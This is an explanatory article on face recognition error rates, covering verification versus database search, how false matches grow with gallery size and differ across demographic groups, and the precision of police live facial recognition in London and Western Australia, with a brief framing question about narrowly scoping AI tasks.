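# Narrow task scoping as a safety property, and how errors grow in open-ended search

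## What separates a one-to-one check from an open search?

Biometric recognition is the automated use of a physical trait, such as a face, a fingerprint or an iris, to establish who a person is. Governments use it at borders and in criminal investigations, and phone makers use it to unlock phones. In all these uses, the software measures how alike two samples are. Its operators can use that measurement in two quite different ways.

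At an automated border gate, a traveller places her electronic passport on a reader, which retrieves her stored photograph. A camera photographs her face, and software compares the two pictures. RAPID in Portugal and SmartGate in Australia, the two systems in Statewatch's *BIOPASS Study II*, both work this way. Travellers don't need to register beforehand because the passport already contains their photograph. By presenting the passport, the traveller claims to be its holder, so the software makes one comparison with two possible outcomes.

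In an open search, a detective might submit a still from a shop's security camera to be compared with a state's millions of driving-licence photographs. The man in the still has claimed no identity and may not know that the picture exists. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, told Consumer Reports that a phone that unlocks for its owner compares just two face images, while a police search runs against "millions or even a hundred million photos". According to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), US immigration agents carry an app that draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images.

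The border gate performs one-to-one *verification*, comparing a sample with the single record of a claimed identity to decide whether both come from the same person. The detective performs one-to-many *identification*, comparing a sample (the *probe*) with every record in a database of enrolled people (the *gallery*) to find out who the sample came from. Much of the trouble with searches arises because that person may not be in the gallery.

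### From picture to decision

The gate and the detective's search use the same basic steps, which Grother (2026) describes in *Face Recognition*. Grother works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs public tests of commercial matchers. The software finds the face in each picture, aligns it, and uses a neural network to convert it into a *template*, a list of numbers that represents its features. It then compares the two templates and computes a single number, the similarity score, which tends to be high for two pictures of one person and low for pictures of different people. The system declares a match when the score is above a set value, called the *threshold*.

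A score can't be interpreted without knowing its scale. For two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, Grother lists scores of 6803.72 from one developer's algorithm and 0.4118 from another's, and both count as strong matches. Templates aren't standardized either. Developers keep their contents secret, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) records sizes from below 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes.

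The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy, weighing the harm of letting a stranger through against the harm of turning away the right person. A score below the threshold does not prove that two pictures show different people, because poor pictures of the same face also score low. NIST warns that developers have not built these algorithms to rule people out.

In the simplest kind of search, the software compares the probe's template with every template in the gallery and sorts the scores. With tens of millions of records, that takes too long for somebody waiting at a screen. IEEE's *Biometric identification* explains that large systems therefore filter the records on other data about the people on file, or use an index that quickly finds similar templates, and then run the full matcher on a shortlist. This takes less computation, but the detective still gets an answer about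 the whole gallery, and anyone in it could appear on his screen.

### What the threshold trades

Grother's example search has eight candidates, with scores of 3.142, 2.998, 1.626, 0.707, 0.330, 0.198, 0.074 and 0.016. Suppose the record scoring 2.998 belongs to the man in the detective's still and the other seven belong to strangers. The third column of the table shows what happens to him as the threshold changes. The last column uses the same scores but assumes the man has no licence in that state, so all eight records belong to strangers.

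| Threshold | Scores returned | If the man's record is the one at 2.998 | If the man is not in the gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | none | missed | correct: no match |
| 3.0 | 3.142 | missed, and one stranger matched | one stranger matched |
| 2.5 | 3.142, 2.998 | found, along with one stranger | two strangers matched |
| 1.0 | 3.142, 2.998, 1.626 | found, along with two strangers | three strangers matched |
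| 0 | all eight | found, along with seven strangers | eight strangers matched |

No threshold in the table finds the man without also returning a stranger, because one stranger resembles the picture more than the man's own licence photograph does. Raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3.5 removes both of them. If every genuine pair scored higher than every pair of strangers, the owner could avoid both kinds of error by setting the threshold between the two ranges of scores. The trade-off arises when those ranges overlap. According to NIST, this usually happens because ageing and poor pictures lower the scores of genuine pairs, while pairs of different people score higher if they are twins or lookalikes.

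The *false match rate* (FMR) is the share of one-to-one comparisons of different people that the system wrongly declares a match. When the man is in the gallery, the example contains seven comparisons with strangers. One scores above 2.5, so the FMR at that threshold is one in seven, and at 1.0 it is two in seven. Seven comparisons are too few to estimate a real matcher's rate. The *false non-match rate* is the share of same-person comparisons that score below the threshold. At the border gate, that is the rate at which honest travellers fail the check.

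Error rates for open searches count whole searches rather than single comparisons. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one match. The *false negative identification rate* (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. A search that returns one wrong person counts the same in the FPIR as a search that returns forty. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), a British test of a matcher for police use, measures the number of candidates separately as "selectivity", the average number above the threshold when the person searched for is not in the gallery.

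According to IEEE, every record added to a gallery gives a stranger one more chance of a coincidental match. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) of an open search should therefore not be treated as equal to the false match rate (FMR) of a one-to-one check.

The errors also affect different people. A false match at the gate lets someone travel on another person's passport. In the detective's search, a false match affects a licence holder who may have been nowhere near the shop and who, as the National Physical Laboratory notes, can become a potential suspect. A miss usually does the licence holder no harm, since the police carry on as though the man in the still were not on file.

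### When the person may not be there

In a *closed-set* search, the person is known to be in the gallery. NIST calls such searches rare and gives two examples. One is a cruise ship where the operator has enrolled every passenger, so each face at the gangway should match exactly one record. The other is matching dental records to the victims of an air crash. In an *open-set* search, the person may not be in the gallery.

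In a closed-set search, the right record is always in the database, and the task is to rank it first. In an open-set search, the person may be absent, so the correct result may be an empty list. Any match the system returns for an absent person is false, however high its score. NIST complains that too many academic benchmarks run only closed-set searches and report how often the right record came first. That figure leaves out cases where the software should have returned nobody.

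Some searches fall between the cruise ship and detective examples, in that the operator has good reason to expect the person. According to the Port of Seattle, airlines at some American airports send the border agency their passenger lists, and the agency builds a temporary gallery of existing photographs for each flight. Each passenger's face is then captured by a camera at the gate and compared with that gallery. The port calls this "identity verification", and it probably feels to the passenger like the passport gate, but it is a one-to-many search of a small gallery that very probably contains her. If there is no match, staff check her documents by hand.

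The implicit claim a person makes to a face recognition system also varies, and NIST sorts applications partly by that claim. A member who walks into a gym that uses face recognition implicitly claims to be enrolled, so the correct result is usually one record. An applicant for a driving licence implicitly claims not to have one already under another name, so the correct result is usually an empty list. A photograph from a crime scene comes with no claim.

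Test designers measure the two situations separately. In its fingerprint evaluation, NIST calculates the FNIR only from searches with a matching record in the database and the FPIR only from searches without one. Neither rate therefore depends on how often a real police force searches for people who are not on file. To know how far to trust a match, the force needs the *precision*, the share of declared matches, or accepted answers, that are correct. Precision depends on both error rates and on the *base rate*, the share of cases examined in which the thing sought is present.

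The table shows how much these quantities can differ. At a threshold of 2.5, the system declares two matches. If the man is in the gallery, one of them is correct and the search's precision is one half. Precision falls to zero if he is absent, even though the matcher, threshold and scores are the same. Over many searches, Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between the error rates, the base rate and the chance that a match is right. As an extreme case, if a stadium's cameras search for banned supporters on a day when none came, every alarm is false, however good the matcher is.

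### Searches that always return names

In the searches described so far, the detective sees only candidates who score above the threshold. Many police searches don't use one. In an investigative search, the software returns a fixed number of the most similar candidates in the gallery, however weak their scores. Grother compares this to a text search, where the user expects a page of results and looks through them. He likens a search with a threshold and no human review to the "I'm feeling lucky" button.

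Candidate lists can be long. For its evaluation, the National Physical Laboratory assumed up to 200 candidates when police search a stored image after the event, and up to six when an officer photographs someone in the street and searches on the spot. NIST asked for 100 candidates in its fingerprint test.

If the software is set to return a fixed number of candidates, it does so even when the person is absent from the gallery, so its FPIR is 100%, as both NIST and Grother point out. Even a perfect matcher would have this rate, because it follows from the setting alone. The bottom row of the table shows such a search. It has no effective threshold, so the search for the absent man returns eight candidates, all of them strangers. The software only ranks the gallery, and a human reviewer has to decide whether anyone in it is the man.

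Agencies write this limit into their rules. The FBI unit that handles such searches provides its candidates as investigative leads that "do not constitute positive identification", according to an internal document quoted in Dark Reading's *FBI Driver's License Photo Searches Raise Privacy Questions*. Under the NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026) policy, a lead from a search does not by itself give officers grounds to stop or arrest anyone.

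Some products fall between a one-to-one check and an open search. In Grother's account of Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to the police, the investigator begins with a threshold. If nothing comes back at 45, he may lower it to 42 and receive two leads. Each step is reasonable because missing a suspect does real harm, but an investigator who lowers the threshold until a name appears makes the search much less likely to come back empty.

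### The question for AI systems

Tasks for other AI systems vary in a similar way. A company may ask a language model to check whether the total on an invoice matches the total on an order. It may also ask the model to find out why customers are leaving, when nobody can list the possible answers beforehand and the true one may not be in the files. The second is an *open-ended task*, in which the system must find or produce an answer from a very large or undefined set of possibilities. Limiting the model to the invoice check would be *narrow scoping*, which means restricting a system to a closed, well-specified task with limited inputs, outputs and uses.

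Face search is an imperfect model for open-ended tasks in general, because resemblance is an unreliable test of identity. Some open-ended tasks have an *exact check*, a test that never accepts a wrong candidate. A proof checker is an example, provided that the theorem is stated as its author intended. A search for a proof may run for a long time and find nothing, but it cannot end with a wrong proof being accepted, as a face search can end with the wrong man's licence photograph.

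The border gate differs from the detective's search in more than the number of comparisons. The traveller claims to be the passport's holder, and the software tests that claim. The gate photographs her under controlled conditions and can retake a bad picture. Only two outcomes are possible, and most people who present a passport are presumably its rightful holders. To make an AI system as dependable as the gate, a designer would have to know which of these features make the gate dependable and whether the system's task can share them. If closed comparisons are more reliable than open searches, is restricting AI systems to them a general safety measure?

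## Why do false matches multiply as a database grows?

Apple puts the false match rate (FMR) of Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when its owner looks at it, at about one in a million, a figure Grother cites. A stranger who picks up the phone gets one comparison, and so has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. A police search with an equally strict matcher might compare a single picture with a million others, with the same chance of a false match each time.

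### Counting the chances

Suppose the man in the detective's still has no licence in the state, and the gallery holds N records. The detective gets the correct result, an empty list, only if all N comparisons score below the threshold. A single comparison with a stranger does so with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, so that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next, these probabilities multiply. The chance that all N scores stay below the threshold is then (1 − FMR)^N. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that at least one does not:

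FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Multiplying out the bracket gives 1 − N × FMR plus further terms, which are negligible when N × FMR is far below one. In that range the formula reduces to FPIR ≈ N × FMR, and a gallery ten times as large produces ten times as many false positives. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* sets out both forms. With an FMR of one in a million, they give these results:

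| Records in the gallery (N) | Average false matches per search (N × FMR) | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12 million | 12 | nearly 100% |

At 100,000 records the approximation is still close, giving 10% when the true figure is 9.5%. At a million it fails, because some searches return several strangers while 37% return none. As the database grows further, the FPIR levels off near 100%, but the candidate list keeps getting longer. With 12 million records, a search for someone who isn't in the database returns twelve strangers on average.

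Grother works through a smaller case, in which a casino compares its visitors with a list of 500 known cheats, using a matcher with an FMR of one in a million. An honest visitor's chance of matching somebody on the list is 500 times one in a million, or one in 2,000. If 10,000 people visit in a day, the casino should expect about five false matches. The expected number of false matches grows with the number of visitors as well as the length of the list, since 10,000 visitors and 500 cheats make five million comparisons. Whether five is a lot depends on how many real cheats visit, which the formula doesn't include.

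By the same formula, a matcher searching 12 million records would need an FMR of about one in 12 billion to return a false match in only one search in a thousand. That is 12,000 times stricter than Apple's figure for a phone.

### The best-scoring stranger

The score between the man's picture and his own licence photograph depends only on those two pictures, so adding other people's records doesn't change it. But the highest score among the strangers tends to rise, because a larger gallery is more likely to contain someone who looks a lot like him.

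In a hypothetical matcher, one stranger in 1,000 scores above 1.5, one in 10,000 scores above 2.0, and high scores keep getting ten times rarer with each half point. The best-scoring stranger typically reaches about 1.5 in a gallery of 1,000 people, 2.5 in a gallery of 100,000, and 3.5 in a gallery of ten million. If the man does have a licence and his record scores 2.998, as in the earlier example, he will probably rank first in the gallery of 100,000. In the gallery of ten million, about ten strangers will outscore him, although his photographs and the software are the same.

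Each tenfold increase in the gallery raises the highest-scoring stranger's score by the same half point, so accuracy should fall with the logarithm of the gallery's size. Phillips, Grother, Micheals and colleagues (2003) found this pattern in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, an American government evaluation. The best system ranked the right person first in 85% of searches among 800 people, 83% among 1,600 and 73% among 37,437. Accuracy fell by two to three percentage points with each doubling of the gallery.

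Accuracy falls in a straight line only if the genuine scores are spread fairly evenly over the range through which the highest score from a stranger rises as the database grows. Modern algorithms score most genuine pairs far above that range, so the same rise reduces their accuracy much less. Grother enrolled his own 2004 portrait among 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. The portrait ranked first, with a high score, when he searched with a 2021 driving-licence photograph and even with a 2014 picture in full profile. One man's photographs can only illustrate the improvement, but nobody could have expected such results from the systems of 2002.

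These ranking improvements don't help when the man isn't in the gallery. In that case, only the threshold can keep the highest-scoring stranger off the list.

### What a higher threshold costs

Grother notes that the usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the gallery grows. In the imagined matcher, a tenfold larger gallery requires a threshold half a point higher. The matcher then misses every genuine pair that scores between the old and new thresholds.

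The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this exchange for FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, the matcher that British police use to search their national database of custody photographs. The testers ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not, against about 180,000 images. Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 99.91% of the searches where that was possible. With thresholds, the false negative identification rate (FNIR), or share of misses, rose as the FPIR fell:

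| Threshold | FNIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 removes more than 90% of the false positives and adds less than one percentage point of misses. Going from 0.85 to 0.90 adds 5.5 points of misses to remove the last 0.2 points of false positives.

The real database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the British parliament's science and technology office. That is about 92 times as many as the test gallery. If the formula holds at that size, more than nine in ten searches of the database for someone who isn't in it would return at least one stranger at a threshold of 0.80, and about one in six would at 0.85. At 0.90, the test found no false positives in 3,914 searches, but that result is compatible with a true rate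 of up to about 0.08%, which would become roughly 7% in the full database.

These extrapolations are rough because the national database has a different mix of people from the test gallery, crime-scene pictures are often worse than the test pictures, and the formula may not fit this matcher. They still show why the police can't take a threshold from a small test and use it unchanged on a large gallery.

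Police forces may also dislike getting fewer potential suspects. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces complained about this when they used a more accurate version of their system, and successfully lobbied to use one with a known bias against women, young people and members of ethnic minorities. When a list of suspects gets shorter, the police can't tell from its length alone whether the software has missed someone it should have found or has stopped returning strangers.

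### Current error rates

Even a mid-ranked algorithm now does well on one-to-one checks. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's algorithm ranked 112th out of more than 350 on pairs of border photographs in NIST's March 2026 results. It wrongly rejected 1.08% of same-person pairs at an FMR of one in a million.

NIST's large mugshot test searches a gallery of 12 million. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that its algorithm had come first in every type of mugshot search. An earlier IDEMIA algorithm led the same test in February 2023, when Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported its share of correct matches as 99.88%, a miss rate of 0.12%.

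The leading search algorithm of 2023 thus missed a smaller share of people than the mid-ranked one-to-one algorithm of 2026. The comparison is uneven, since mugshots are more carefully posed than border photographs and the two algorithms come from different companies. Still, it shows that a search need not miss more people than a one-to-one check. A search does need a far lower FMR, and its miss rate means little without the FPIR.

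Some false positives in the 12-million test may not be software errors. Grother attributes the highest scores between strangers partly to clerical errors, where one person is recorded under two identities and the software correctly matches a pair that the test counts as strangers. The other cause he gives is twins and siblings.

A headline figure for mugshots also doesn't show that some groups are harder to find. In another NIST test, with a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs, Grother reports that a Clearview AI algorithm from February 2024 failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when their enrolled pictures were taken in their early teens and the search pictures ten years later. The algorithm was most accurate for people between 30 and 60.

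### Where the formula fails

The derivation assumed that comparisons are independent and equally likely to produce a false match, but neither assumption holds for real pictures. Grother shows that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a stranger's, and that false matches become more common as the head turns away from the camera. A bad probe image is therefore likely to match several people at once, while a good one matches nobody.

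Suppose the average FMR is one in a million and the gallery holds a million records. If every probe carries the same risk, the FPIR is 63%. If instead one probe in ten carries ten times the average risk and the rest carry none, the FPIR is about 10%. Both cases average one false match per search, but in the second case a tenth of the searches produce all of them. The average number of false matches per search is N × FMR whether or not the comparisons are independent, and the FPIR cannot exceed it. The full formula can greatly overstate how many searches return a false match.

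A false match rate (FMR) measured on random pairs of people understates the risk for anyone whose relatives are in the database. Random pairing will almost never compare a woman with her own sister, but a state's licence database contains whole families. By Grother's figures, about 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin. If half the population were in the database, roughly one in 290 of the people outside it would have an identical twin in it.

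Raising the threshold does little to prevent false matches between identical twins. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included one such pair. The software never misidentified either twin as the other, but comparisons between them scored within the normal range for two pictures of the same person. The laboratory excluded these comparisons from its analysis of searches for people who were not in the database. Any threshold high enough to separate the twins reliably would also reject many genuine matches.

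For some algorithms, the FPIR hardly grows. The formula describes software that makes N separate one-to-one comparisons and reports the scores above the threshold. NIST finds that most search algorithms work like this but a significant minority don't. Some stabilize the highest scores that strangers receive, so that the FPIR stays roughly constant as the gallery grows. One way to do this is to judge each score against the others from the same search, so that a record has to stand out further when the gallery contains many lookalikes. This is similar to raising the threshold automatically, and presumably it still makes the software miss some genuine matches. An owner of such a system can't predict its FPIR from one-to-one results and has to run test searches.

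### Who is mistaken for whom

So far one FMR has stood for everybody. In fact it varies with the sex, age and origin of the two people, and NIST extends the formula to allow for this. Write FMR_ij for the rate at which a person from group i falsely matches a person from group j, and n_j for the number of people from group j in the gallery. While the risks are small, the FPIR for a person from group i is the sum over all groups:

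FPIR_i ≈ Σ_j FMR_ij × n_j

Putting the rates in a matrix and the group sizes in a column turns the sum into a single multiplication, FPIR = FMR × n. Multiplying each group's FPIR by the number of searches for its members gives the group's expected number of false matches.

Grother's example divides a gallery of 100,000 records into two groups. Group A has 20,000 records and a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100,000 among its own members. Group B has 80,000 records and an FMR of one in ten million. Nobody falsely matches a member of the other group.

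| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the gallery | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| FMR within the group | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| FPIR (approximate) | 20% | 0.8% |
| False matches in 1,000 searches | 200 | 8 |

Group A makes up a fifth of the gallery and half of the searches, yet it accounts for 96% of the false matches.

Changing the gallery can reverse the order of the groups, even if the one-to-one rates stay the same. With 200 records from group A and 99,800 from group B, the FPIR is 0.2% for A and about 1% for B, although A's rate in one-to-one checks is still a hundred times higher. A ranking of groups from one-to-one tests therefore doesn't show which group will have more false matches in a search.

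The matrix also shows that narrowing a search makes it safer only to the extent that it removes plausible wrong candidates. If a detective looking for a member of group A filters all of group B out of the original gallery, he removes 80% of the records but none of the false matches, because the people he removed were never likely to be confused with his suspect.

NIST notes that specialists widely consider the FMR for fingerprints and irises to be about the same for all groups, in which case the sum reduces to N × FMR. Faces, however, carry visible signs of sex, age and ancestry, and people tend to falsely match others who share them. But NIST also finds significant rates of false matches between males and females aged 12 to 20.

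### How large the differences are

NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects, which Grother summarizes, found higher false match rates for women, for East Asian and African people, and for the old and the very young. The size of the gaps varied greatly between algorithms. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that the training pictures account for at least part of the problem.

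Grother gives one-to-one figures for an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in March 2023, with the same threshold for everyone. The false match rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. By the formula, a gallery of fifty Nigerian women over 65 would return a false match in about half of the searches for another woman from that group. A gallery of fifty young Polish men would return a false match in about 0.3% of searches for another young Polish man.

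False match rates also differ between demographic groups when NIST tests searches directly. For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold so that one in 500 searches for East European women who were not in the database returned a false match. At that threshold, Grother reports, one algorithm returned a false match in about one in 16 searches for East Asian women and one in 1,300 for East European men.

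The National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police matcher compared six groups, each with about 30,000 images in the gallery. The misses shown here are at a threshold of 0.90 because few occurred at lower settings.

| Group | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.70 | FNIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 9.9% |
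| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 9.5% |

A group can have few errors of one kind and many of the other. Black men, for example, had few false positives at 0.80 but the most misses at 0.90. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% figure is uncertain by several points in either direction. Even so, the gap between Black women and Black men at 0.80 is far too large to be due to chance, though the gap between Asian women and Asian men could be.

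Age groups rank differently for false matches in one-to-one comparisons and in database searches. NIST's one-to-one tests found higher false match rates among older people. In the British searches, at the 0.80 threshold, people aged 42 to 76 had the lowest false positive identification rate of any age group, 0.1%, compared with 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29. The two tests used different algorithms and age bands, but the British gallery probably explains part of the contrast. Only about a quarter of its images showed people over 40, so a search for an older person had fewer people of a similar age to match.

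The consequences of a false match fall on people in the database, and their risk also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory examined the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for all six groups, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrests, 9% were Black women and 29% were white men. It concluded that the mix of searches can matter more than the algorithm's bias. The bias is still visible after reweighting, because Black women made up only about 1% of those arrests and white men 69%.

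Newer software may reduce the differences between groups. Cognitec, which makes the police matcher, told Biometric Update that later versions are more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The British government has chosen an IDEMIA algorithm for its new national service. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test, that algorithm has settings that combine high accuracy with no significant variation between groups.

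"No significant variation" describes a test of a particular size, and a difference too small to establish in one gallery can matter a great deal in a much larger one. At a threshold of 0.85, the old matcher's FPIR was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white men, and the laboratory judged the differences in false positives at that setting to be statistically insignificant too. If the formula held and the gallery grew 92-fold, from 180,000 to 16.5 million, with the same mix of people, 1.2% would become about 67%.

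## How far can a match be trusted when few of the people searched are on the list?

Suppose a police officer gets an alert that a passer-by resembles someone on a list of wanted people. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the chance that a passer-by who isn't on the list will set off an alert. The officer needs to know the precision, which is the chance that the alert is right. Precision depends on both the FPIR and how many of the people passing by are on the list.

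Police call this kind of search *live facial recognition*. They mount cameras on a van or a wall, and software compares every passing face with a gallery called a watchlist. When the software finds a match, it alerts officers nearby, who decide whether to speak to the person.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose a million people pass the cameras and 1,000 of them are on the watchlist, a base rate of 0.1%. The software detects 90% of the listed people, which gives 900 correct alerts. It also raises a false alert for one in 1,000 of the 999,000 others, which gives 999 false alerts. Of the 1,899 alerts, 900 are correct, a precision of 47%, even though the software raises no alert for 99.9% of the unlisted people.

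Bayes' rule is the same count written for any numbers. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate (one minus the false negative identification rate, FNIR) and f the FPIR, then

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The rule is often easier to use as a ratio:

correct alerts / false alerts = b / (1 − b) × d / f

The first fraction depends on who is in the street, and the second on the matcher, its threshold, the watchlist and the cameras. With the figures above, d / f is 900, so an alert multiplies the odds that a passer-by is on the list by 900. Those odds started at 999 to one against, so after an alert they are still slightly worse than even.

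This table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes the number of listed people in the crowd of a million.

| Listed people in the crowd | Correct alerts | Precision if f is 1 in 1,000 | Precision if f is 3 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 47% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 90 | 8% | 97% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09% | 23% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

### Two records from London

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) now gets about three false alerts per million faces scanned. Between September 2024 and September 2025 it scanned 3,147,436 faces. POST counts 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. The Met's own announcement, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), also gives ten people falsely alerted among more than three million faces.

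The British Transport Police began a facial recognition trial at London stations in February 2026. By June they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Big Brother Watch campaigns against the technology and took the figures from the newspaper Metro. The false alert rate was again about three per million, but precision was zero.

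One false alert gives only a rough estimate of the false alert rate. The 95% confidence interval for one event in 330,000 runs from 0.08 to 17 per million. For the Met's rate, based on ten events, the interval is 1.5 to 5.8 per million. The railway trial's precision is just as uncertain, since a system that is right nine times out of ten will get its first alert wrong one time in ten.

The absence of correct alerts is much better evidence. The Met had about 657 correct alerts per million faces, and at that rate the railway police would have had about 217 by June, too many for bad luck to explain why they had none. The trial has since grown, but its results have changed little. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reported at the end of September that the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests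 directly from the technology.

The watchlist probably explains most of the difference. The British Transport Police say in their answers to common questions that during the trial they list only people of interest to their own force, and use only their own custody photographs. A man wanted by the Met for robbery could therefore walk through Euston station every morning without setting off an alert, even with the software working correctly. The same document cites the Met's experience of roughly one error in 230,000 recognitions. At that rate, we would expect one or two false alerts in 330,000 faces, and there was one.

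The software could also have missed listed people, for instance because station concourses are harder to film than streets. The counts don't show which explanation is right, because the number of correct alerts depends on the product b × d, so a good detector with few listed people to find can produce as many as a poor detector with many. The software is unlikely to be the cause, though, because the British Transport Police (2026) use an NEC algorithm that the Met and South Wales Police had already sent to the National Physical Laboratory for testing.

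A trial in Croydon, south London, is a closer comparison in size. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the force's fixed cameras there, with one false alert. The six-month trial led to over 170 arrests, according to the force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026).

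Base rates vary within one force as well. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists two deployments from last summer with nearly equal crowds, the same threshold and watchlists of about 18,000. In Brixton on 17 July, 28,555 faces produced 25 correct alerts, while near Leicester Square on 6 August, 28,189 faces produced one. Neither deployment had a false alert. If each crowd had the Met's average risk of about 0.09 false alerts, the expected precision would be 99.6% in Brixton and about 92% near Leicester Square.

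### From seven wrong in eight to one wrong in two hundred

Facial recognition had a much worse reputation in 2020. On 27 February that year, the Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus against a watchlist of almost 7,300. The Independent's *Facial recognition technology scans 13,200 people in London* reports eight alerts, seven of them wrong. Officers questioned five innocent people and arrested one woman wanted for failing to appear in court.

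The Western Australia Police Force ran a larger trial from June to October 2026. Its *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) reports 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect, among 1,380,882 faces.

| Deployment | Faces | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 1 | 7 | 814 | 12.5% |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,067 | 10 | 3.2 | 99.5% |
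| British Transport Police, February to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 283 | 9 | 6.5 | 96.9% |

The Australian trial had twice the Met's false alert rate and less than a third as many correct alerts per face, but about 97% of its alerts were still correct. Its three deployments at the Perth Royal Show scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about a quarter as many per face as the rest of the trial. If false alerts were as common at the show as in the trial overall, one or two of those 15 were wrong, and precision there was about 90%.

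The ratio form of Bayes' rule shows that the Met's improvement came mostly from fewer false alerts. At Oxford Circus in 2020 there was one correct alert for every seven false ones, and by 2024–25 there were 207 correct alerts for every false one, an improvement of about 1,400 times. Correct alerts per face rose nearly sixfold, while false alerts per face fell by a factor of about 256. The sixfold figure is very rough because it relies on a single correct alert in 2020. The false alert rate at Oxford Circus was also unusually high. A deployment in Stratford two weeks earlier scanned 4,600 faces without any alert, and including it lowers the 2020 false alert rate from 814 to 530 per million.

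The Met has since gone back to Oxford Circus with a watchlist more than twice as long. Its 2026 log lists four deployments there, with a total of 151,875 faces and 38 alerts. The force classes all 38 as true, though it marks two as unconfirmed. At the February 2020 rate of false alerts per face, those deployments would have produced about 124 false alerts.

Police and campaigners have argued for years over how to report the error rate of facial recognition software. The Met divides false alerts by the number of faces seen. Big Brother Watch (2023) objected that this measure ignores the number of true matches and so makes the software look more accurate than it is. Campaigners instead divide false alerts by all alerts. At Oxford Circus in 2020, the error rate was about 0.08% by the Met's measure and 87.5% by the campaigners'.

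Both figures are calculated correctly. A shopper who wants to know her risk of being stopped by mistake should use the first, and an officer deciding how to approach a man the system has flagged should use the second. The rate of false alerts per face also applies, roughly, to a new street with the same software and watchlist, whereas the share of alerts that are wrong depends on how many wanted people walk there. The Met's record has improved by the campaigners' measure too, with the share of false alerts down to 0.56% in 2025, according to South West Londoner (2025).

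### One false match in five billion comparisons

In 2024–25, the Met compared every face that passed its cameras with a watchlist of roughly 16,000. For 3.15 million faces, that is about 50 billion comparisons. There were ten false alerts, which implies a false match rate (FMR) of about one in five billion. The 2020 deployment at Oxford Circus involved some 63 million comparisons and seven false alerts, a rate of one in nine million.

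These figures are estimates, because the police estimate how many faces they see, a commuter who passes twice is counted twice, and comparisons aren't independent. Still, the difference from an ordinary one-to-one check is large. If the Met had used a matcher with the false match rate Apple gives for Face ID, one in a million, about 1.6% of passers-by would have set off a false alert. That would have been about 50,000 people in the year, against 2,067 correct alerts, for a precision of about 4%.

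A large search can therefore be precise, as long as the matcher is good and the threshold is strict enough for the size of the list. According to Big Brother Watch, the Met was quoting a false alert rate of one in 6,000 in 2023. At that rate, scanning the crowds of 2024–25 would have produced about 525 false alerts, and precision would have been near 80%. POST gives the threshold for 2024–25 as 0.6, and the Met's log lists 0.64 for every deployment in 2026. The records don't show how much of the improvement since 2020 came from the software and how much from the threshold.

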